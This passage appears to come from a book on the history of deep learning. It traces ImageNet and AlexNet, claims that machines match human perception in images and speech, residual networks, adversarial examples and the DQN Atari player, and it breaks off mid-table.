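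The 2009 version of ImageNet had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories, and it attracted little interest. The journalist Dave Gershgorn, quoted in Deep Dojo's *The Story Behind ImageNet*, reports that a leading conference accepted it only as a poster and that the team handed out ImageNet pens to draw people in.

### The yearly contest

In 2010 Li and her colleagues started a contest using part of the collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives its rules and results. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and could check their progress on another 50,000. They then ran the programs on 100,000 or more test photographs and submitted the labels for scoring. From 2011 the organisers kept the correct test labels secret. An older contest, PASCAL, had only 20 classes and fewer than 20,000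 photographs in 2010. It had a single class for dogs, whereas the ImageNet contest had 120 breeds from 2012.

Labelling every object in every photograph would have cost too much, so each photograph had one label. But a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program had no way to determine which of the two was the label. The organisers therefore allowed five answers per photograph and counted an error only if none matched the label (the top-5 error). Random guessing gives a top-5 error of 99.5%. They also tried counting only the first answer (the top-1 error), and penalising a program less for confusing two dog breeds than for confusing a dog with a ship. All three measures ranked the entrants in the same order.

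### Hand-designed features in 2010 and 2011

A team led by NEC Labs America won in 2010 with a top-5 error of 28.2%. Its program first described many small patches of each photograph. One description, SIFT, divides a patch into a grid of 4 by 4 squares and records how strongly the brightness in each square changes in each of eight directions, giving 128 numbers. Another, local binary patterns, records which of a pixel's neighbours are brighter than the pixel itself. The program then combined the descriptions of all the patches into one long list of numbers, which support vector machines used to choose the class. The team averaged six such models.

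The winning entry in 2011, from Xerox Research Centre Europe, had an error of 25.8%. It combined its patch descriptions into a Fisher vector, which records how the patches in one photograph differ from typical patches. It then trained a separate weighted sum for each class.

In both programs the labels affected only the final weighted sums, as in Rosenblatt's perceptron. If the patch descriptions left out something that distinguishes two breeds of dog, more labelled data could not recover it. The best program of this kind in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, no better than the year before. The 2012 task may have been slightly harder, since AlexNet's design had an error of 17.0% on the 2010 photographs and 18.2% on the 2012 ones, but progress with hand-designed features had clearly slowed.

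### AlexNet layer by layer

Ilya Sutskever, one of Geoffrey Hinton's graduate students, believed that neural networks would improve with more data. In 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky, a fellow student, to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), an account from the Computer History Museum in California. Hinton told the museum that Sutskever thought they should do it and Krizhevsky made it work.

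Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a network with eight layers of weights. Its input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The numbers of weights in this table follow from the sizes of the layers:

| Layer | Size | Input to each unit | Weights, including biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 maps | 11 × 11 pixels in three colours | 35,000 |
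| Convolution 2 | 256 maps | 5 × 5 units in 48 maps | 307,000 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 maps | 3 × 3 units in 256 maps | 885,000 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 maps | 3 × 3 units in 192 maps | 664,000 |
| Convolution 5 | 256 maps | 3 × 3 units in 192 maps | 443,000 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 units | all units in the pooled maps | 37.8 million |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 units | all 4,096 units | 16.8 million |
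| Output | 1,000 units | all 4,096 units | 4.1 million |

As in LeNet-5, the convolutional layers contain only a few per cent of the weights. A pooling layer after the first, second and fifth convolutional layers shrinks each map. LeNet-5 averaged each two-by-two block of units, whereas AlexNet takes the largest output in each three-by-three block. AlexNet's blocks overlap because they start two units apart.

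After the first two convolutional layers, the network also divides each unit's output by a number that grows with the outputs at the same position in neighbouring maps. A strong response in one map therefore weakens the responses in neighbouring maps. The hidden units are rectified linear units. On CIFAR-10, a small network of these units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than one with tanh units.

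The output layer converts its 1,000 totals into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which raises e to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of all the results. With three classes and totals of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Training raises the logarithm of the correct class's probability.

The network was too large for one graphics card, which had 3 gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky put half of the maps on each of two cards. To limit the time spent moving data, the cards exchanged signals only at certain layers. The third convolutional layer received signals from all the maps in the layer before it, but the second, fourth and fifth received them only from maps on the same card. In every training run, without anyone having planned it, the first layer on one card came to detect mainly edges regardless of colour, and the first layer on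 the other came to detect mainly colours. Training took five to six days, with 90 passes through the photographs.

### Dropout

Sixty million weights are a lot to learn from 1.2 million labels. Each label picks one of 1,000 classes and so contains about 10 bits of information. Together the labels contain about 12 million bits, or one bit for every five weights. The first two fully connected layers, which had about nine tenths of the weights, were the most likely to overfit.

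Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained these two layers with dropout, a method from Hinton's group. Each unit in the layers has a 50% chance of dropping out for each training picture, so a different random set drops out each time. A unit that drops out sends no signal forward, and backpropagation doesn't change its weights. In testing, all the units are active, so the network halves their outputs to compensate for having about twice as many active units as in training.

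Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) explain in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* why dropout should help. In ordinary training, a unit can learn to detect something that is useful only when certain other units correct its mistakes. Such combinations of units may fit the training pictures perfectly but fail on new ones. With dropout, those other units are often missing, so each unit has to detect something that is useful in combination with many different sets of units.

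The other reason is that averaging the predictions of many networks usually reduces test error. Training many large networks takes too long, but dropout in effect trains a different network on each picture, with all the networks sharing their weights. Halving the outputs then approximates averaging the predictions of these networks.

For a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, the halved network gives exactly the geometric mean of their predictions. Suppose such a network has a single hidden unit and gives "cat" a probability of 88% with the unit and 50% without it. The geometric means are √(0.88 × 0.5) = 0.66 for "cat" and √(0.12 × 0.5) = 0.24 for "not cat". Scaled to add up to 100%, these become 73% and 27%. Halving the unit's output also gives "cat" a probability of 73%.

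On the MNIST digits, dropout reduced the errors of an ordinary fully connected network from 160 to about 130 out of 10,000, and to about 110 when it also dropped a fifth of the pixels. On the TIMIT speech test, it reduced the error from 22.7% to 19.7%. On the 2010 ImageNet photographs, an earlier version of AlexNet with dropout had a top-1 error of 42.4%, compared with 48.6% for a network without it.

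However, the gain of 6.2 percentage points on ImageNet came from both dropout and the larger network that it made usable. According to an appendix, the network without dropout lacked the two large fully connected layers because they made its results worse. Dropout also doubled the training time, from about two days to four.

### Altered copies of the training pictures

Making altered copies of training examples, now usually called data augmentation, had already helped with digits. For ImageNet, Krizhevsky's program first reduced every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels. Each time the network trained on a photograph, the program cut out a patch of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position and sometimes flipped it from left to right. There are about 32 possible positions in each direction and two versions of each patch, so one photograph yields 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 training pictures. These are very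 similar, so they help much less than 2,048 separate photographs would, but the network learns from them that moving or mirroring an object doesn't change its class.

The program also shifted the colours of all the pixels in a picture by a random amount, following the ways that red, green and blue values tend to vary together across the training set. The effect resembles a change in the brightness or colour of the light. The computer's ordinary processor prepared these copies while the graphics cards trained the network on the previous batch, so they added no training time.

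To classify a new photograph, the network processed five patches, one from each corner and one from the centre, along with their mirror images, and averaged the ten predictions.

### The 2012 result

| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Toronto, seven networks, two of them with extra training data | 15.3% |
| Toronto, five networks, contest data only | 16.4% |
| University of Tokyo | 26.2% |
| University of Oxford | 27.0% |
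| Xerox Research Centre Europe and INRIA | 27.1% |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.6% |

The 16.4% error rate is fairer to compare with the other entries than the often-quoted 15.3%, because two of the seven networks behind the lower figure had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of about 15 million pictures. With 100,000 test photographs, luck cannot explain the gap between Toronto and Tokyo. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0% to 16.8% for Toronto and 25.7% to 26.7% for Tokyo.

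A single network had an error of 18.2%, so averaging does not explain the result either. The Toronto group had done most of its experiments on the 2010 photographs, whose test labels were public, so it could have unintentionally tuned the network to them. But the 2012 test labels were secret, and the five networks had the same error on the 2012 test photographs as on those the group had used to check its progress.

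The network's first answer was still wrong for about 41% of the 2012 photographs. On a larger set with 10,184 classes, a version with one more layer had a top-5 error of 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best earlier result.

### Which design choices mattered

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured several of their choices separately, mostly on the 2010 photographs. The figures are reductions in error, in percentage points:

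| Choice | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging five networks instead of using one (2012 photographs) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Keeping a middle convolutional layer instead of removing it | about 2 | not given |
| Two cards, with twice as many maps in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging predictions over ten patches | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Dividing outputs by those of neighbouring maps | 1.4 | 1.2 |
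| Changing the colours of training pictures | over 1 | not given |
| Overlapping pooling blocks | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Each of these layers has only about 1% of the network's weights, so removing one hardly changes the network's size. The drop in accuracy probably comes from having one fewer step to combine simple features into complicated ones.

No single choice in the table accounts for AlexNet's lead. On the 2010 photographs, its top-5 error was 8.7 points below the best published result with hand-designed features. The table omits the most important measures, dropout and the shifted and mirrored patches, because the group gave no test errors for AlexNet with either one removed. It reported only that the network overfitted substantially in both cases, and that without the patches it would have had to use a much smaller network. Rectified linear units mattered mainly because they saved time; without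 them, the group could not have tried such large networks.

### How sudden was the change?

Most of AlexNet's techniques already existed. LeCun had used convolutional networks and distorted training images to recognise digits. Dan Cireşan's group in Switzerland had trained convolutional networks on graphics cards, and Hsu credits its network, DanNet, with winning four image-recognition contests before AlexNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues acknowledged that their two-card design resembled one of Cireşan's. The newest technique, dropout, was only a few months old.

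The Toronto group's own results improved in steps. In July 2012 its best network had a top-1 error of 42.4% on the 2010 photographs, only 3.3 points better than the best hand-designed system. The abstract on the conference's website, apparently from a later draft, gives 39.7% for a network with 500,000 units. The final paper reports 37.5% for one with 650,000.

The best score in the contest improved suddenly, by 9.4 points in 2012 after a gain of 2.4 points in 2011. Hsu argues that DanNet's victories had not changed the field because they were on smaller sets of pictures. This is plausible, since several quite different methods had done almost equally well on MNIST. A set of 1.2 million varied photographs gave a large network more room to outperform other methods.

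Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* makes the stronger claim that AlexNet needed both ImageNet and the CUDA system for programming graphics cards to succeed. The evidence mostly supports this. The network tended to overfit even with 1.2 million photographs, so a much smaller set would not have been enough. A training run took five to six days on two graphics cards. Without the 40-fold speed-up that Cireşan's group had measured, it would have taken a single processor more than a year, and Krizhevsky needed many runs.

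### The other entrants change method

When Krizhevsky presented the network at a conference in Florence in October 2012, experienced vision researchers were unconvinced, according to Hsu, although LeCun called it a turning point. Opinion had changed by the next contest, in 2013. It drew 24 teams, compared with 21 in the first three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. The winner, Clarifai, had an error of 11.7%, and nine of the 18 teams in the classification task beat the previous year's winning error of 16.4%.

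Almost all of the 36 teams that entered in 2014 used convolutional networks. Google won with an error rate of 6.7%, and Oxford came second with 7.3%. In 2012 Oxford had used hand-designed features and had an error rate of 27.0%. Its new networks had up to 19 layers of weights, compared with AlexNet's eight. The test photographs were the same from 2012 to 2014, so the error rates are comparable.

Convolutional networks took longer to take over object detection, where a program must also find every object and draw a box around it. The University of Amsterdam won this task in 2013 with hand-designed colour features, and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. Its mean average precision, a measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, was 22.6%. Google won the next year with a convolutional network that scored 43.9%. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that extra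 training data accounted for only a few points of such gains.

Other teams could switch quickly partly because Krizhevsky had published his training program. Many of the 2013 and 2014 entries cite the Toronto paper as their basis. In March 2025 the Computer History Museum released AlexNet's original 2012 source code, after five years of talks with Google, which had bought the three researchers' company. Many of the programs already online as AlexNet are reconstructions from the paper.

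Li and Deng had hoped that ImageNet would lead to breakthroughs in object recognition, but they listed the return of neural networks among its unexpected outcomes. They had also expected researchers to make more use of WordNet's hierarchy, which AlexNet ignored. AlexNet treated the 1,000 classes as unrelated, so mistaking a husky for another dog counted as much in training as mistaking it for a ship.

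Progress was uneven across classes. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result on each class by any entrant from 2012 to 2014. For 121 classes, including the red fox and the stingray, at least one program had recognised every test photograph. The hardest classes included hooks, water bottles, velvet and restaurants, with accuracy as low as 59%. Objects made of metal or transparent material were especially difficult. The average error kept falling, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winner's top-5 error as 2.25% in 2017, the contest's last year.

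## Machine perception compared with human performance

When the ImageNet contest ended in 2017, the winning top-5 error was less than half the best-known human error of 5.1%, which came from a single person. Every claim that machines see or hear as well as people depends on who the people were, how hard they tried and what the test left out. One of the earliest such claims concerned German traffic signs.

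### German traffic signs, 2011

Researchers in Bochum filmed about ten hours of driving on German roads and cut out 51,840 pictures of traffic signs in 43 classes. They used 30 pictures of each physical sign, taken as the car approached, and put all 30 in either the training set or the test set so that a program could not recognise a test sign by a background it had seen in training. Each picture showed one sign with a narrow margin, so programs had to classify the signs but not locate them.

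In the first, online stage of the contest, the best program labelled 98.98% of the test pictures correctly, about as well as the 36 people who labelled them. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) gives the human score as 99.81% but ranks it between programs at 98.97% and 97.88%, so the figure is probably a misprint for 98.81%. The labelling software moved on after a single click, so slips of the mouse counted as errors.

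The final used 12,630 new pictures. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) reports that 32 people labelled about 400 pictures each, seeing each one at its original size, enlarged, and with stronger contrast. Some people may have had harder pictures than others, so the organisers also tested eight people on the same 500 pictures and asked the best of them to label the whole test set over several sessions.

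| | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of convolutional networks | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best person | 99.22% | about 99 |
| Average of 32 people | 98.84% | about 147 |
| Single convolutional network | 98.31% | about 213 |
| Best method without a neural network | 96.14% | about 488 |

The committee, built by Cireşan's group, averaged the outputs of many networks. The group's paper, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), gives the human error rate as twice the committee's. That figure is for the average person, and the best person made only about one and a half times as many errors as the committee.

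If the committee and the best person were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. This calculation treats the pictures as independent, but they come in sets of 30 showing the same sign. A single overexposed right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the committee's errors.

The committee's lead came from speed-limit signs, which made up a third of the pictures. It got 99.47% of them right, with about 22 errors, while the best person got 98.32% right, with about 70. On all the other signs combined, the committee made about 46 errors and the person about 29. The person had trouble reading blurred digits on small, distant signs. The best person made no errors on pictures more than 45 pixels across, whereas the programs got worse again on the largest pictures, probably because of motion blur. A driver can wait for a distant sign to get closer, so the committee's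 advantage matters less on the road than in the test.

Later networks widened the lead. The leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik, which ran the contest, lists one at 99.71%, or about 37 errors.

### Residual connections

Networks for ordinary photographs needed more layers than those for traffic signs. By 2014 the best had about 20, but adding more made them worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that a plain network with 34 layers had a higher error than one with 18.

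Overfitting could not explain this, because the deeper network also did worse on its training pictures. The deeper network could have matched the smaller one if its first 18 layers had copied that network and the other 16 had passed their inputs on unchanged. Training failed to find this solution or any other as good.

He and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft Research, made passing the input on unchanged the starting point. They grouped the layers into blocks of two or three and added each block's input to its output:

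output = x + F(x)

Here x is the block's input and F(x) is what its layers compute. Suppose three units have outputs of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, and the best result would raise the second to 0.8. Plain layers would have to produce all three values, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. The layers in a residual block only have to produce the changes, 0, 0.1 and 0. If no change is needed, their weights can all be zero.

The table gives the top-1 errors of networks with the same number of weights at each depth:

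| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Residual connections also give error signals a direct route back through the network. When x rises slightly, x + F(x) rises by the same amount plus any change in F(x), so the slope is 1 plus the slope of F. This resembles the memory cell of an LSTM network. But vanishing signals probably did not hold back the plain networks. He and colleagues trained them with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's totals to a standard average and spread, and found that the error signals stayed a reasonable size. They suspected that the plain networks learned extremely slowly. Training for three times as many steps did not solve the problem, and they left its cause open.

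With residual connections, Kaiming He and colleagues could train a network with 152 layers, which still needed less computation per picture than Oxford's 19-layer network of 2014. Six residual networks together won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%. On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, however, a network with 1,202 layers did worse than one with 110, with a test error of 7.93% compared with 6.43%. Its training error was below 0.1%, and the researchers attributed the worse result to overfitting.

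### Where the human error of 5.1% came from

Microsoft researchers beat the human score on ImageNet in February 2015 with an error of 4.94%, which they reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). *Introduction to Computer Vision* wrongly credits their later residual network with being the first to do so.

The human score comes from an experiment by Russakovsky and colleagues, in which two people chose up to five of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for each photograph. Their screen listed every class with 13 example pictures. The first labeller, Karpathy, practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500, at about one a minute. The second practised on 100 and labelled 258.

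| | First labeller | Second labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,500 | 258 |
| Human top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| Error of GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, on the same photographs | 6.8% | 5.8% |

Machines overtook the second labeller in 2013, when the winning error was 11.7%. It is less clear when they overtook the first labeller, whose 5.1% error was measured on 1,500 photographs and could have shifted by about 1.1 percentage points either way by chance. The 4.94% result is therefore a tie, and the residual networks' 3.57% was the first contest-winning score clearly below the first labeller's.

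The two labellers also tended to make different mistakes. At least one of them was right on 97.6% of the 204 photographs that both had labelled, compared with 95.1% for GoogLeNet. Contest entries normally average several networks, but the human score did not combine the labellers' answers.

Russakovsky and colleagues went through the first labeller's errors and GoogLeNet's on the 1,500 photographs:

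| Cause | Share of human errors | Share of GoogLeNet's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar breeds or species | 37% | 7% |
| Overlooking that a class was on the list | 24% | none |
| Several objects in the picture | 16% | 24% |
| Small or thin object | none | 21% |
| Photo filter that changed colours or contrast | none | 13% |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other likeness | none | 6% |

More than half of the human errors came from not knowing categories such as dog breeds or from losing track of the 1,000 classes, which are failures of knowledge and memory more than of sight. GoogLeNet's typical errors, such as missing the sunglasses on a person's face, were perceptual. Microsoft's *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* said that its result did not make machine vision better than human vision in general, because programs still misidentified everyday objects that people found trivial to recognize.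 Microsoft's networks missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights.

### New photographs and better labels

A low error on one test set also doesn't show how well a network would do on other photographs of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set of 10,000 photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took the photographs from the same website and years as the originals, and gave workers the same instructions for checking them.

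"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) tested networks on new images collected by following ImageNet's original procedure, and every network did worse than on the original images. The best network's top-1 accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, and its top-5 error rose from about 4% to about 10%, a loss equivalent to roughly five years of progress. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

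The obvious suspicion was that researchers had tuned their networks to the old test set for years. In that case the newest networks should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder than the originals. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the networks scored almost as well as before. A small difference in how people select the pictures can therefore change a network's score by more than the margin by which networks had "beaten" a person.

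In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would also find the new photographs harder. Five of them trained for about two months and then labelled 1,000 photographs from each test set. They also changed the scoring, allowing one guess and accepting any correct label. Accepting only the official label is too strict, because about 18% of the old photographs had more than one correct label. Allowing five guesses can be too lenient. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, for example, so a program can name all five for any photograph of a turtle.

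| | Old photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 50-layer residual network | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best network, trained on a billion extra pictures | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Weakest of the five people | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Strongest of the five people | 97.3% | 96.5% |

The people scored about the same on both sets, so the new photographs were harder only for machines. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person got over 99% right on both sets, while the best network got 95% on the old set and 89% on the new one. By this measure, all five people also beat the networks of early 2015 by 3 to 9 percentage points.

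This is much better evidence than the 5.1%, but it also has weaknesses. The five participants were specialists with a 400-page guide to the classes, and three of them had checked labels for the test photographs at least six months earlier. Remembering the photographs probably did not matter much, since the best performer was not one of those three.

By 2022 the best networks had reached about 97% with this kind of scoring. *When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed their remaining mistakes and found that nearly half were not mistakes, while 40% were obviously wrong to a person. Some of the progress may also have been specific to the original labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* reports that recent gains shrank substantially when people relabelled the photographs more carefully. Recht and colleagues had copied the original labelling procedure, so their test could not have exposed a network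 that had learned that procedure's quirks.

### Transcribing telephone speech

Speech recognition had a similar dispute. In October 2016, Wayne Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft announced that a combination of convolutional and LSTM networks had reached "human parity" in transcribing telephone calls. The standard test had two parts, Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk freely. The score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

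Researchers had long quoted an old estimate of about 4% for the human error rate. Microsoft measured the rate by sending the recordings through its ordinary transcription service, where one professional typed the words and a second listened again to correct the transcript. A few months later, George Saon and colleagues at IBM repeated the measurement with three transcribers chosen for their good work on earlier projects and a fourth who checked their transcripts. They used the best transcriber's result as the human score.

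| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| People, as measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| People, as measured by IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Both human scores are valid, but Microsoft's reflects routine professional work, while IBM's reflects what a good transcriber can do with care. In August 2017 Microsoft reported an error of 5.1% on Switchboard, which matched IBM's human score. But machines had an advantage on that test, because most of its speakers also appear in the training recordings. On CallHome, where the talk is looser, machines matched only the less careful transcribers, and IBM's system still made about 50% more errors than its best transcriber.

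### Adversarial images and texture

Two systems can get the same score and still work differently. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google found they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. Such pictures are called adversarial examples.

Backpropagation makes it easy to find small changes to an image that cause a network to misclassify it, because it can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, just as it does for changes to each weight. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to change every pixel in a photograph of a panda by about one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels. GoogLeNet, whose error rate on ImageNet had come within two percentage points of that of the better of two human labellers, then classified the panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

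Goodfellow attributed adversarial examples to many tiny changes adding up. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 inputs. Suppose a unit receives all of them through weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and each input changes by 0.007 in the direction that raises the total. Each change adds only 0.00007, but together they add 10.5, enough to switch almost any unit on. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically shift the total by about 0.03. This is why networks can handle ordinary noise well and still fail on adversarial examples.

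The weakness extends beyond altered computer files to physical objects. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white patches on a real stop sign, and a network classified it as a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. Human drivers are used to stickers on signs and would still stop.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, because nobody can compute the gradients of a human brain and use them to search for images that fool it. People may have a milder form of the weakness. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that images designed to fool several networks also led people to make more errors when they saw the images for less than a tenth of a second. Changes as small as those to the panda do not fool people who have more time to look.

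Networks can also rely on different features from people even when no one is trying to fool them. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the shape about 96% of the time, while a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet did so only 22% of the time. Ordinary photographs hide this difference because the shape and texture belong to the same object. The network's reliance on texture fits an earlier finding by Russakovsky and colleagues that the best programs of 2012 to 2014 recognised 94.6% of objects with a little texture but only 90.5% of those with none.

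The preference for texture came largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues re-rendered the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. The same kind of network trained on these images classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time.

### Current models and easy visual questions

Researchers now compare human vision with large AI models that take in text and pictures and answer in words. Naming the main object in a photograph is no longer hard for these models, so newer tests focus on visual tasks that are easy for people but hard for models.

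*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions, more than half of them with pictures. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. For each question, at least one model had answered wrongly while the researchers were writing it. They also kept a group of questions only if at least three of four people had solved its original version.

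Newer models have overcome most of these difficulties. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, led by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 97.8%. The people, who worked alone with pen and paper, got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though the selection favoured them. Kelly and colleagues attributed all the human errors to slips, such as leaving out a letter when copying.

The strengths of people and models are almost reversed. The human figures in this table cover all the candidate questions, and the models' figures only the ones that survived, so only the order within each row is meaningful:

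| | Mathematics and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 84% |
| Average of 18 models | 98% | 83% |

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting. Many of these errors were counts that were off by one. More reasoning time raised the share of groups that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon solved consistently from 55% to 98% in mathematics and symbols, but only from 67% to 70% in vision.

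A model counted as consistent on a group of four versions of a question only if it answered each version correctly four times. GPT-6.2 Astra did so for 90% of the vision groups, and the next four models for 70% to 82%. Kelly and colleagues did not give people the same test, though they present the results as showing a weakness of models. If people's errors were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 21% of the time. People who understand a question probably do better than that, but nobody knows whether they would beat the best model.

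Other recent tests also point to perception as a weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tested 24 models on intuitive judgements about scenes, 53% of the failures came from misreading what was visible and only 5% from abstract reasoning. The rest mostly involved things that a viewer has to infer, such as what someone in the picture intends. When five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so taking a vote among several models would often not help.

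The largest measured gap is in tasks that require examining a picture piece by piece, such as counting separate regions. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 such problems. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which is strong at reasoning and programming, solved 3.5%. Both models have since had more capable successors, which the test did not cover.

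## Learning Atari games from screen images

In 2013 the London company DeepMind trained convolutional networks to play Atari games from only the screen image and the score. A program that plays a video game makes thousands of decisions in a row, and each one changes what appears on the screen, whereas a photo classifier's answer doesn't affect which picture it sees next.

The Atari 2600 was an early home console with 128 bytes of memory and a one-button joystick. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, notes that its graphics are too simple to make recognizing objects hard, so the difficulty lies in choosing what to do. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) gave researchers a common interface to hundreds of these games, so they could test one learning method on many tasks.

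### Q-learning

TD-Gammon needed only a value for each position, because it knew the rules and could work out where every move would lead. An Atari program doesn't know what the screen will look like after it pushes the joystick left. Q-learning avoids the problem by estimating a value for each action in each situation. Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. After each action, the program updates its estimate:

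new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action there. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. As in temporal-difference learning, the estimate moves towards a target, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), that is partly an estimate too.

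Suppose the program's estimated value for moving left is 2. It moves left and earns 1 point, and the best action in the next situation has an estimated value of 3. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. With α at 0.1, the estimate for moving left rises by a tenth of the gap between it and the target, from 2 to 2.197.

Q-learning calculates the target using the best next action, even if the program then takes a different one. The program can therefore learn about good play while trying random actions, which it must do to discover anything new.

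### Why neural networks made Q-learning unstable

Q-learning converges to the right values if a table stores each value separately and the program keeps trying every action in every situation. Atari games have too many possible screens to fit in a table, so a network has to estimate the values, and its estimates can grow without limit.

A network with a single weight, w, can illustrate how values keep growing when they should not. Suppose it gives one position the value w and the next position the value 2w. There are no rewards and the game ends after the second position, so both values should be 0. If w is 1, the target for the first position is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, and training raises w. This also raises the value of the second position, which raises the target again. At a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update and passes 11,000 after 100 updates. Training on the second position would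 pull w back towards 0, so the values keep growing only if the program trains mostly on the first.

According to Parr, researchers tried for 20 years after TD-Gammon to repeat its success on other problems, but often got bad play or weights that went to infinity. Most went back to weighted sums of hand-designed features.

In their 2015 *Nature* paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues attributed unstable training to the moving targets and two problems with the training data. Successive screens are almost identical, so the network trains on long runs of similar examples. A small change in the network's value estimates can also change how the program plays, and therefore what it trains on next. For instance, if moving left becomes the highest-rated action, most of the new training examples will soon come from the left side of the screen.

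### The deep Q-network

DeepMind called its network the deep Q-network, or DQN. Its input is the last four screens, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It uses several screens because a single screen of a game like Breakout shows the ball's position but not its direction. The output layer has one unit for each joystick action, up to 18 of them, so a single forward pass gives the values of all the actions. The 2015 version had three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 512 units. It had about 1.7 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million.

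The program chose an action on every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, and repeated it on the frames in between. It began by acting entirely at random and gradually reduced the share of random actions to 10%. In training, every gain in score counted as +1 and every loss as −1, so that one learning rate would suit games with very different scoring.

Two techniques kept the training stable. In experience replay, the program stores the most recent million steps, each made up of the situation, action, reward and next situation. For each update it draws 32 of them at random. This breaks up the runs of similar screens and lets the network learn from the same step several times. It would also fix the problem in the one-weight example, because the program would draw the second position as often as the first.

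DQN also computes its targets with an older copy of the network, which stays fixed for many updates before the current weights replace it. In the one-weight example, a fixed copy alone would only slow the growth. The researchers had no proof that their method would converge, with or without the fixed copy.

DeepMind tested both techniques by removing them. Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 6*, a Stanford University lecture, gives the scores:

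| Game | Neither | Fixed targets only | Replay only | Both | Both, but one layer of weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
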